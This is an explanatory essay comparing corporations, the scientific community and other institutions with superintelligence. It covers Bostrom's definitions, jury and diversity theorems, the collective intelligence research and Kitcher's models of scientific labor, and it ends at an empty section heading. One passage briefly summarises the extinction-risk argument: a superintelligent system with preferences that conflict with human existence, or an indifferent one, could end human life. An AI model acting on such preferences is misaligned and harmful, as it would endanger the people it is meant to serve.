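# Science, search engines and recommender systems as collective minds, and what the comparison shows about AI risk

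## What does it mean to call an institution a superintelligence?

No one person could design every part of a smartphone, because nobody lives long enough to learn all the fields involved, which include chip layout, radio engineering, optics, battery chemistry and operating systems. Yet large companies release new phones every year. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses this example to show that an organisation can carry out cognitive tasks far beyond any of its members, so long as the work can be divided into pieces small enough for one person.

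Some writers conclude from cases like this that superintelligence, a word most people connect with future machines, has existed for a long time. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a November 2025 talk in which the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research said that superintelligence is "already all around us", because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures have capabilities that people lack on their own. Other writers make the same claim about the scientific community, search engines or social-media feeds. If they are right, people have centuries of experience living with superintelligence, which might be reassuring or alarming about AI, depending on how well one thinks people have managed it. But the word has several meanings, and whether an institution qualifies depends mostly on which one a writer means.

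A more modest term is collective intelligence: the ability of a group, with its tools and rules, to solve problems, measured by what the group achieves as a whole. It comes in degrees, and some committees have very little of it. *Superminds Test* (2026), a paper on large societies of AI agents, follows a 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues in setting a stricter condition:

*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max *f*ᵢ(*x*)

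Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is what member *i* produces alone on problem *x*, *I* is the interaction structure (roughly, who reads and answers whom), and *g* is what the group produces. The group has to beat its best member working alone. Adding or improving members does not guarantee this, since people who never read one another's work are still working separately, however many or capable they are. Much of the group's ability therefore depends on how its members interact. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) attributes a significant portion of human problem-solving capacity to institutions rather than brains, meaning the rules, norms and organisations that let people work at scales and over time spans no individual could manage.

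### From the world brain to the corporation

The idea is older than the electronic computer. History of Information's *H. G. Wells and the "World Brain" or "World Encyclopedia"* reports that the novelist H. G. Wells lectured on a world encyclopaedia at the Royal Institution in London on 20 November 1936. He later published the lecture with related essays as *World Brain* (1938). organism.earth's *Herbert George Wells* reproduces a passage in which he told people who worked on documentation and bibliography that they were beginning "a sort of cerebrum for humanity", which would give the whole human race a memory and a perception of current reality. People had yet to build what Wells described, which was mostly a memory, a place to gather and sort what humanity knows.

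The biogeochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and the Jesuit philosopher Pierre Teilhard de Chardin developed the idea of the noosphere, a "sphere of reason" that human thought adds to the planet. After computer networks spread, other writers began to describe a "global brain". They hold that the internet increasingly ties its users into one information-processing system, which forms part of a nervous system for the Earth. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge suggested that such a network might one day "wake up". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds it more plausible that many people's work on search, filtering and software agents will, over many years, provide the basis for some more unified intelligence.

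In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued that people already share the planet with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations, which control a large part of the world's wealth. He thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small. Glen Weyl takes a similar view in his lectures. At Columbia University in December 2025, he said "we are the superintelligence", according to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*.

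### Bostrom's three forms

Most of the vocabulary in this debate comes from Bostrom's book. He calls an intellect superintelligent if it is far better than today's ablest people at a wide range of very general mental tasks. Very different systems could fit that definition, so he divides superintelligence into three forms.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Nick Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

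Bostrom defines a *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". His example is MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion has the ability of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such people alive at once, and its population would produce new ideas extremely quickly.

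A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom describes it as exceeding human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence exceeds that of chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. Chimpanzees could not do physics even if they thought faster or there were more of them.

These forms suit different work. Collectives do best on tasks that call for many kinds of skill and on parallel tasks, which many workers can split among themselves and do at the same time, particularly if people can check each part separately. Bostrom's examples are building a space shuttle and running a hamburger chain. A speed superintelligence would have the advantage on long serial tasks, in which each step needs the one before it. Quality matters most when the parts of a problem depend on one another so heavily that nobody can solve them separately.

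Present institutions have something of the collective form and nothing much of the others. AISafety.info points out that no number of people working together will write an operating system in one minute. It adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded. (That is a guess, of course. Nobody can run the trial.)

### A bar that moves with the present

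But Bostrom does not count today's institutions even as collective superintelligences, partly because of how he defines the term. A collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every cognitive system of the early twenty-first century, including existing companies, states and academic fields. None of these can qualify, however impressive it is, because it would have to outperform itself.

Bostrom thinks no moderate improvement would, on its own, come anywhere near making existing institutions superintelligent either. His examples are a 50 per cent rise in world population, a teaching method that fits the school day into four hours, a better format for conferences, and a filtering algorithm that better predicts how people will rate books and films. The last is a recommender system, software that chooses items for each user by predicting how that user will respond.

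Bostrom accepts that one could regard present-day humanity as approaching superintelligence if the baseline is Pleistocene humanity rather than a more recent one. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and people have gained writing, cities and printing.

A relative bar doesn't quite suit how people use the concept. If something special happens once a machine reaches a certain level of ability, we would expect something similar once an organisation reaches it, so comparing the two requires the same level for both. A relative bar makes more sense if the worry is about power. A system far more capable than its contemporaries may be able to get its way whatever they do, but one that would have astonished people in 2014 and is ordinary by the standards of 2100 has no such advantage.

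### Better than one person

Weyl instead compares institutions with a single human being, not with other institutions, when he credits them with capabilities that humans do not have on their own. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* makes the same comparison when it describes organised groups as intelligences that "routinely outperform individual humans". So "superintelligence already exists" and "no superintelligence exists yet" can both be true, because "superintelligence" means something better than any one person in the first claim and something far better than anything that exists in the second.

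Earlier definitions also compared superintelligence with individual humans. In a 1965 definition quoted in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the mathematician I. J. Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Weyl also relaxes the "all" condition, and needs only that institutions do some things that no individual can. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared superintelligence with the best individual brains, but required it to outperform them in practically every field. He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. He granted that they perform tasks no individual can, but argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, he noted, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

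Anybody can telephone a company and talk to an employee, but whether the company itself can hold a conversation depends on whether we count the employee's conversation as the company's. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates the problem with a thief who takes chewing gum from a branch of the retailer Target. An employee can try to stop the theft as quickly as any individual could, but the organisation adds no problem-solving at that moment. Whatever thinking it contributed went into procedures and incentives over the preceding months or years. If everything that any member can do counts as the organisation's own performance, a large firm passes the individual test almost automatically. If only the joint work counts, the firm is slow, and it fails at conversation and many other things.

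Weyl's claim is true on the terms he sets, and nobody in this debate needs to deny it. Bostrom conceded its substance in 1998. But other writers drew their conclusions about a system far ahead of every existing institution, and applying those conclusions to existing institutions requires further argument.

### Better than a research field

*From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines superintelligence by comparison with institutions. It uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) has to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work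 in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, perhaps ten times faster or more.

Twenty thousand experts working on one problem for ten years would put in 200,000 years of work, which the machine would have to outdo in about a year.

The 2010 date keeps the comparison with humans fixed, since people become more capable as their tools improve. Without it, the human team could in the extreme case build an ASI, let it solve the problem, and so match an ASI on any task. Experts with 2010 technology and ten years cannot do that. There is also a practical reason to use a group rather than an individual. One AI system might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues did not want to have to decide whether that makes it one thing or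 many.

The report's standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is higher than what any real research field achieves. It defines a "collective" as the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the whole human population, could hypothetically achieve. Researchers in real fields are spread over thousands of problems, and they compete, duplicate work and quarrel. An AI system could therefore outperform every existing field and still not meet the standard. The report also allows that a system that matched human experts everywhere without surpassing them would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, somewhere between its definitions of AGI and ASI.

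Genewein and colleagues also use the word in its older sense. When discussing AI systems built from many agents, they write of human general intelligence aggregating into "superintelligent social and organizational entities", even though by their own definition an ASI has to outperform those entities.

### Capability, agency and experience

All of these yardsticks measure capability, meaning what a system can get done. People who call an institution a mind often also mean that it acts as one agent with its own aims, or that it has subjective experiences. Adult humans have capability, agency and experience together, which is probably why people so easily confuse the three, but other systems can have some of them without the rest.

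A group agent is an organised group that forms its own judgments and goals and acts on them with reasonable consistency. The corporation is the standard legal example. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the philosopher Christian List's account of such collectives as the most systematic recent one. On that account, social scientists represent some collectives as goal-directed agents and could not otherwise make sense of those collectives' behaviour.

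Kuipers reaches a similar view from computer science. A standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it, and a company fits this definition. It stores knowledge in databases, memos and, above all, the heads of its staff. It draws inferences through business processes, and it makes plans and carries them out. His best-known evidence is Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which he thinks would have been impossible had Jobs and Apple been the same agent. Kuipers considers the objection that a group of senior managers simply won a political struggle. He agrees that they did, but replies that the struggle was also how the company decided, much as competition between neurons settles what a brain does. The case shows that a large company is distinct from its most powerful member, but it is less clear whether it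 shows an agent over and above the managers who prevailed.

Kuipers thinks a corporation is unlikely to be conscious in any meaningful sense. Since it cannot feel pain, fear or shame, he concludes that it has no conscience either. This is consistent with his view that corporations are agents.

A system can be highly capable without being an agent. Bostrom's MegaEarth meets his definition of a collective superintelligence, but he describes it as loosely integrated, and its people need not share a plan. He thinks such a collective might become a single mind only if it were much more closely integrated. Conversely, a village gardening club with a constitution and an elected committee may form decisions and stick to them, which gives it a fair claim to be a group agent even if it has no exceptional abilities. Having experiences is a third property, and a mouse in pain has it regardless of how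 capable the mouse is or whether it counts as an agent.

Arguments about superintelligence differ in whether they require capability, agency or consciousness. Bostrom's definition deliberately leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. In the passage that *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, he allows that subjective experience might matter greatly for some moral questions, but he is concerned with what superintelligence would cause. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the argument for extinction risk is that superintelligent systems may have preferences that conflict with human existence, and would have the power to act on them. This argument requires agency and capability, but not consciousness. The same source adds a variant that requires less agency, in which the system ends human life without aiming to, because it does not really care. An institution that is merely very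 capable resembles this indifferent system more closely than the hostile one.

A collective superintelligence need not be wise. Bostrom imagines an organisation with a very large number of very efficiently coordinated knowledge workers, who together can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. It neglects precautions against existential risks, grows explosively for a short time and then collapses. Bostrom writes that it would still be a collective superintelligence if its problem-solving ability were high enough.

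## When does a group outperform its best member?

A group can do better than its average member and still do worse than its best one. It would then do better to rely on the best member alone, if it knew who that was. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which groups outperform all their members, and psychologists have tested small groups in the laboratory. A group's performance depends largely on whether its members make different mistakes and on how it uses their answers.

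### Voting

The oldest result is the jury theorem, which the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and their errors are independent, meaning that one member's error makes another's no more or less likely. As the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), the probability that the majority is right rises and approaches 100 per cent.

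If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right in 64.8 per cent of cases. With 101 voters it is right in about 98 per cent. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, which over many tosses will almost certainly come up heads more than half the time.

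Getting near-certainty out of mediocre judges this way depends on their judging independently. Suppose that half the time every member repeats one shared signal, such as a newspaper story, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and that the other half of the time they judge independently. Each member is still right 60 per cent of the time. But when they all repeat the story, the group is right only if the story is, so even a very large group is right in at most 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 80 per cent of cases.

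| Number of voters | Always independent | Shared signal half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

Going from 101 voters to a million adds about one percentage point.

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that their votes still have common causes. Jurors hear the same witnesses, share the same concepts and sit in the same hot courtroom. If a witness lies convincingly, most of them will probably be wrong, and a bigger jury is even more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for such cases, provided that misleading circumstances are no more common than equally helpful ones. Larger groups then still do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the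 probability that the circumstances favour the truth, which is 80 per cent in the newspaper example.

Condorcet also assumed that all members are equally competent, so a group that outperforms one member outperforms them all. In real groups, some members are better judges than others. Suppose an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Even if their errors are independent, the majority is right only 74.4 per cent of the time, less often than the expert alone. With ten such colleagues the figure is 79.4 per cent, and with twelve it is 80.6 per cent, slightly better than the expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable. If each new member is less competent than the last, the group's accuracy can fall towards 50 per cent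 as it grows. A group could give its experts more votes, but often nobody knows who they are, and indicators such as a university degree may be misleading.

### Averaging guesses

When the answer is a number, a group can average its members' guesses. The diversity prediction theorem, which the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page popularised, relates the group's error to its members' errors:

(*c* − *θ*)² = average of (*sᵢ* − *θ*)² − average of (*sᵢ* − *c*)²

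Here *θ* is the true value, *sᵢ* is the guess of member *i*, and *c* is the average guess. The group's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses, which measures how spread out the guesses are. This follows from algebra, so it holds for any set of numbers.

Suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 36, and the true value is 20. Their average guess is 22, so the group's squared error is 4. The individual squared errors are 100, 0 and 256, which average about 118.7. The squared distances of the guesses from 22 are 144, 4 and 196, and their average, the variance, is about 114.7. Subtracting the variance from the average individual squared error gives 4, the group's squared error. This relationship holds for any set of guesses, and a variance is never negative, so the group's squared error can never exceed the average of its members' squared errors.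 But the group can still do worse than its best member, as it does here, because one person guessed exactly right.

If somebody who guesses 14 replaces that person, the guesses 10, 14 and 36 average exactly 20, although the closest guess is off by six. Replacing the perfect guesser with a worse one has made the group outperform its best member, because the high and low errors happen to cancel.

Making a group more diverse does not always make it more accurate. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the two terms on the right of the formula come from the same guesses, so changing one generally changes the other. If the third person in the original group guesses 66 instead of 36, the variance rises from about 115 to 595, but the average squared error rises from about 119 to 739, so the group's squared error rises from 4 to 144.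 Romaniega criticises a lecture in which Page blamed the madness of crowds on like-minded people who are all wrong, since a crowd can also be very diverse and very wrong. Page is more careful in a later book, which Romaniega quotes, and warns that choosing the most diverse forecasters makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate ones.

### Improving on one another's work

Voting and averaging combine finished answers, but people can also continue working on a solution where someone else got stuck. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated this with a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An "agent" in their simulation is a search rule made of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. It tries each step length in turn, moves ahead by that many points if the value there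 is higher, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher value. In a group, the next agent starts where the last one stopped, and the agents continue until none of them can find a higher value.

Hong and Page compared a group of the ten agents that did best alone with a group of ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the best performers averaged 92.56 as a group and the random agents averaged 94.53. In one representative run the best single agent scored 87.3, so both groups beat their best member. According to Hong and Page, the random group did better because top performers tend to use similar steps and therefore get stuck in the same places.

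Hong and Page also proved a theorem that assumes no agent ever makes a solution worse, no agent always finds the best solution, and for every solution except the best, some agent can find an improvement. It also assumes that a single agent has the highest average score. Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger random draw. They summarize this as "diversity trumps ability".

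The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), replied that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once repaired. It needs the added assumption that no two solutions have equal value, since otherwise an agent can move to a different solution without improving anything. To show why she thinks the rest is trivial, she assigns six agents to the faces of a die. Fifty throws almost certainly produce a group that includes all six agents, who by assumption always find the best solution together. The best fifty results from 10,000 throws are almost certainly fifty copies of the same top agent, which find only what a single copy finds. So the theorem compares all the agents working together with one agent working alone. She notes that people are different, since ten humans painting a house probably wouldn't all paint the same wall, as ten copies of an algorithm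 would.

Thompson also reran the simulation and argued that the random groups succeeded because of their randomness. Groups she selected for maximum diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median random group.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) dismisses most of Thompson's objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but finds considerable value in her point about randomness. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues treat the simulation as the main evidence and the theorem as a partial explanation of it. In their own 1,000 runs, nine random agents beat the nine best performers 97.6 per cent of the time, by about 2 per cent on average. They disagree with Thompson about randomness, because Hong and Page's measure counts the rules (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different although they contain the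 same steps. Groups that Grim and colleagues built to cover as many different step lengths as possible did significantly better than random ones.

But Grim and colleagues also found that the result depends on the problem. On a purely random ring, success on one problem does not predict success on the next, so the "best" agents are merely lucky. The researchers made the ring smoother by setting random values only every few points and drawing straight lines between them, so that small improvements could lead to larger ones. Once the random values were more than about four points apart on average, a group of the best performers beat a random group, though by very little. Skill also carried over from one ring to another, as one would expect of real expertise. When agents could use a wider range of step lengths, the random groups again outperformed the best performers. *Modeling cognitive diversity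 in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

A simpler reason why both sorts of group beat their best member is that every agent scores solutions in the same way and the group never accepts a worse one. Romaniega shows how much this matters by proving a rival theorem in which ability trumps diversity. He gives the diverse group one member who replaces one particular solution with a worse one, and he ends the search when two members keep reversing each other's changes. The diverse group then sometimes fails, while the able group always succeeds. Romaniega chose his assumptions to suit his conclusion about as freely as Hong and Page did. Still, the original model fits a team that can test each new engine on a bench much better than it fits a cabinet arguing about foreign policy.

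### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. Its two studies tested 699 people, one in 40 groups of three and the other in 152 groups of two to five. The tasks included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources.

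Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores in the first study and 44 per cent in the second. The next largest factor accounted for 18 and 20 per cent respectively. In the first study, *c* also predicted how well a group then played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

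Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the cleverest member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with how well members could read emotions from pictures of people's eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to have a lower *c*. These results compare groups with one another, so they don't show whether any group beat its best member, but they suggest that having clever members is not enough to make a group perform well.

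*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong evidence for the factor. Woolley and Thomas Malone, one of her original co-authors, were on the team. How the members worked together was the strongest predictor of *c*, ahead of their individual skill.

*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reviews criticisms of the collective intelligence factor, *c*. Credé and Howardson reanalysed data from six studies and found that *c* explained little of the groups' performance. Barlow and Dennis found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by text, and Bates and Gupta found that individual intelligence accounted for much of *c*.

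In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) pooled eight independent samples with 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on separate tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), which corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variation. Only samples totalling 366 groups had controlled for the members' own intelligence, which is necessary before crediting the group with something extra. The same researchers found almost no correlation (0.06) between individual IQ and group performance, but *High-performing teams* cautions that this figure comes from just five samples and is unlikely to be reliable.

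Even supporters of the factor have revised their view of it. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed data from 22 studies, with the same totals of people and groups as the 2021 analysis, and now favour a hierarchy with three factors. Some small groups probably are better than others across a range of tasks, but the evidence that this is largely separate from their members' intelligence is much weaker. Results from groups of five people in a laboratory also may not apply to a company with 100,000 employees.

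### What everyone already knows

Discussion should help a group because members can share what they know. For example, three people might be choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Bob. All three know the same four good points about Bob. Ann has six equally good points, but each person knows a different two of them. Each person therefore starts out preferring Bob by four points to two, although together they know enough to prefer Ann by six to four. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

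Groups are bad at using information that only one member has. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026), a paper mainly about groups of AI agents, cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies of human groups. Groups whose members held different information discussed substantially more of what they all knew than of what only one member knew. They were also far less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the complete information.

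Discussion before a vote gives each member more evidence, but it also makes their judgments more alike, and so less independent. If the three people spend the meeting agreeing about Bob, their judgments become more alike and they learn nothing. A chair who asks each of them what they know about Ann would probably help more than a fourth person who has read only Bob's file.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

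Engineers can do much of the work of designing an airliner in parallel, with different people working on the wings, engines and landing gear, as long as they agree on how the parts fit together. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the best passenger aircraft Boeing could design would probably be far better than the best any one of its engineers could design alone. Scientists divide up their research in a similar way.

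Extra workers on a serial task spend much of their time waiting for somebody else to finish the step before. Most real projects contain some serial work. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, of which 100 hours must happen in sequence and the rest can be split freely. One person needs 1,000 hours and 901 people need about 101, but a million people still need slightly more than 100. (In practice they would need far longer, because somebody would have to organise a million people.)

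Other tasks are hard to divide because they require one good judgment about a whole situation. One example from Arbital is a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. The company could pick its strongest player, but its other employees probably wouldn't help that player play much better.

Arbital's real example is the 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World", a team that anyone could join over the internet and that chose its moves by vote. Kasparov won. Each move in chess depends on the position left by earlier moves, so the team could not have different people work out the opening, middle and end of the game separately and then combine the results. It could divide some of the analysis, since different people can examine different replies at the same time.

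Kasparov was not on the World's team, so his win does not show whether the World played better than its own best member. A single game is also limited evidence. It does show that a very large group of weaker players will not necessarily play as well as Kasparov.

According to Arbital, business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. This judgment is informal and not backed by data, but it is plausible, because strategy is hard to divide and a company cannot test a ten-year plan before choosing it. A firm may therefore be worse than some of its employees at deciding which aircraft to build, even if it is far better than any of its engineers at building them.

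### When adding people helps

Which of these conditions matter most depends on whether the group is voting, searching for a solution or dividing up a job. Adding a person is most likely to help when:

- The newcomer makes different mistakes from the people already there. Another reader of the same newspaper adds little.
- The newcomer is not much less accurate than the others, or the group knows enough to give that person's opinion less weight.
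- The members can recognise an improvement when they see one, and can reject a change that makes things worse.
- The newcomer knows something or has a method that the others lack, and the group actually gets to hear about it.
- The work splits into parts that people can do at the same time, and fitting the parts together takes less effort than the newcomer saves.

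## How does the scientific community find out what no scientist could?

The scientific community consists of all working researchers and the journals, instruments, funding and norms through which they share and check results. Nobody manages it, though governments and foundations decide what to pay for. Within those limits, researchers mostly choose their own problems, and no official makes sure that somebody is working on every promising idea. Science still meets most of the conditions under which adding people helps a group. Researchers know different things, can often test one another's ideas, and can divide much of their work into parts.

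### From a hunch to a textbook

Suppose a kidney specialist suspects that an old blood-pressure drug also slows a kidney disease. She has to decide whether the question is worth several years of her time, which depends partly on who will fund it and whether a rival is about to answer it. If she goes ahead, she needs colleagues who can do what she can't, such as a statistician to design the trial and a chemist to measure traces of protein in blood samples. None of them can fully check the others' work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025) describes the same situation in particle physics. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in 1985 that there may be no participant in a large physics experiment who fully understands the evidence for its result, so the participants have to trust one another.

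When the trial is over, the specialist publishes the results. In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Vale and Hyman divide claiming a discovery into two steps, disclosing it to the worldwide community and having other scientists validate it. Journals usually begin the second step before publishing, by asking other specialists to check the paper for faulty methods and judge whether the work is original and important. But a 2013 literature review by Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reported bias by gender, language, nationality and prestige, and found that reviewers were often inconsistent with one another.

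Criticism continues after publication. In *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, a 2024 book with the same title as the encyclopedia's article, Miller sets out an argument that even a reflective, open-minded person typically can't get rid of all her biases on scientific matters by herself. Critics who start from other assumptions can suggest readings of the evidence she would never have considered, such as that her patients improved because they also changed their diet. Another hospital may then repeat the trial with different patients and slightly different equipment to see whether the effect still appears.

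If it does, the result goes into treatment guidelines and eventually into textbooks. Scientists also keep what they know in graphs, models and physical apparatus, as Miller notes. A student can use a mass spectrometer without repeating the century of physics behind it. Stored knowledge does not have to be strictly true. Newtonian mechanics is false, but teachers teach it because it is accurate enough for many purposes. This storage probably gives science its largest advantage over a single person, who would have to spend a lifetime rediscovering what a first-year student now reads in a term.

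### Why researchers don't all try the same thing

The weak point in this process is the first step. If everybody chooses the most promising approach, nobody tries the others.

Suppose two scientists want to solve the same problem. Method A works with probability 0.6 and method B with probability 0.5, independently, and a method that works will work for anyone who uses it. If both scientists use A, the community solves the problem with probability 0.6. If they use one method each, the community fails only when both methods fail, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of success is 0.8. But if each scientist sensibly picks the method more likely to work, both will use A.

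A scientist who wants credit reasons differently. Suppose that solving the problem earns one unit of credit, which she and her colleague split evenly if both succeed, and that he is already using A. If she joins him, her expected credit is 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.30. If she takes B, she gets all the credit when only B works (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20) and half of it when both methods work (0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.15), for a total of 0.35. So she takes B out of self-interest, which gives the community its 0.8 chance of solving the problem.

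Credit won't always achieve this. If B worked only 40 per cent of the time, using both methods would still raise the community's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.76. But the second scientist would expect only 0.28 units of credit from working on B, so she would join her colleague on A.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed a larger version of the problem. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of a "very important molecule". They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so everyone uses them, and no one has found the structure yet.

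Kitcher gives each method a formula for its chance of success when *n* people work on it:

*p*(*n*) = *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Each added worker helps less than the one before. For simplicity he assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. With *N* chemists in all, that chance is highest when (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) ÷ 2*k* of them work on the first method.

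With 20 chemists, *p*₁ = 0.6, *p*₂ = 0.3 and *k* = 0.5, this gives the following results:

| How the chemists choose | Using X-rays | Building models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the more promising method | 20 | 0 | 60% |
| A planner finds the best split | 11 | 9 | 89% |
| Everyone chases a prize | 14 | 6 | 88% |

In the last row, each chemist using the successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize, and chemists switch methods whenever that improves their own odds. With 14 on X-rays and 6 on models, nobody gains by switching. Their community is then nearly as likely to succeed as the planner's, although none of them is trying to help the community.

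This works less well if a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher models such cases with a second formula, in which the chance of success rises slowly as the first people join, then faster, and then levels off. Suppose 40 chemists all use X-rays, and either method needs ten people to reach its full potential. Each chemist has a 1.5 per cent chance of the prize. One who left to build models alone would have a chance of about 0.8 per cent, so nobody leaves. But if five left together, they would have a 15 per cent chance of finding the structure, or 3 per cent each. Kitcher concludes that it can help to have laboratory directors who take their whole team with them when they change their minds.

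Scientists in these models compete for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains the priority rule, the custom of giving credit to the first discoverer, as a way of directing effort to where it benefits society most. Once one team has solved a problem, a second solution usually adds little, so the second team gets little credit. In the two-method example, if every successful scientist got full credit regardless of who else succeeded, the second scientist would expect 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B, and would go back to A.

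Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is and how many colleagues have chosen it. He defends this as an idealisation of the rough judgements real scientists make, such as that a field is overcrowded. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, argued that assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models are unrealistic. When they weakened these assumptions in simulations, they sometimes got the opposite results. So credit can spread scientists across methods, but the models give little idea of how often it does in practice.

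### What second place is worth

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much scientists lose by coming second. They used a public database of protein structures to identify 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished work on the same molecule before either published. The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations, which gave them 44 per cent of the pair's total, so the races were far from winner-takes-all. The 822 structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a penalty of 59 per cent, and they thought the chance of losing such a race was 27 per cent when it was about 3 per cent.

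A smaller penalty does not necessarily weaken Kitcher's argument. If two equally matched rivals compete for a fixed amount of credit, each can expect half of it, whether the winner takes everything or only 56 per cent, so they have the same reason to look for a less crowded problem. A bigger gap between first and second mostly gives them a reason to hurry. In a companion paper, Hill and Stein found that competition to publish first leads scientists to rush and lowers the quality of their work.

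Credit doesn't depend only on being first. When a high-reputation laboratory beat a low-reputation one, it received 65 per cent of the pair's citations, but in the reverse case the winner received 46 per cent, less than the loser. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2020) object to the usual defence of the priority rule on related grounds, because credit also depends on how news of a discovery spreads.

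### Can scientists tell one another too much?

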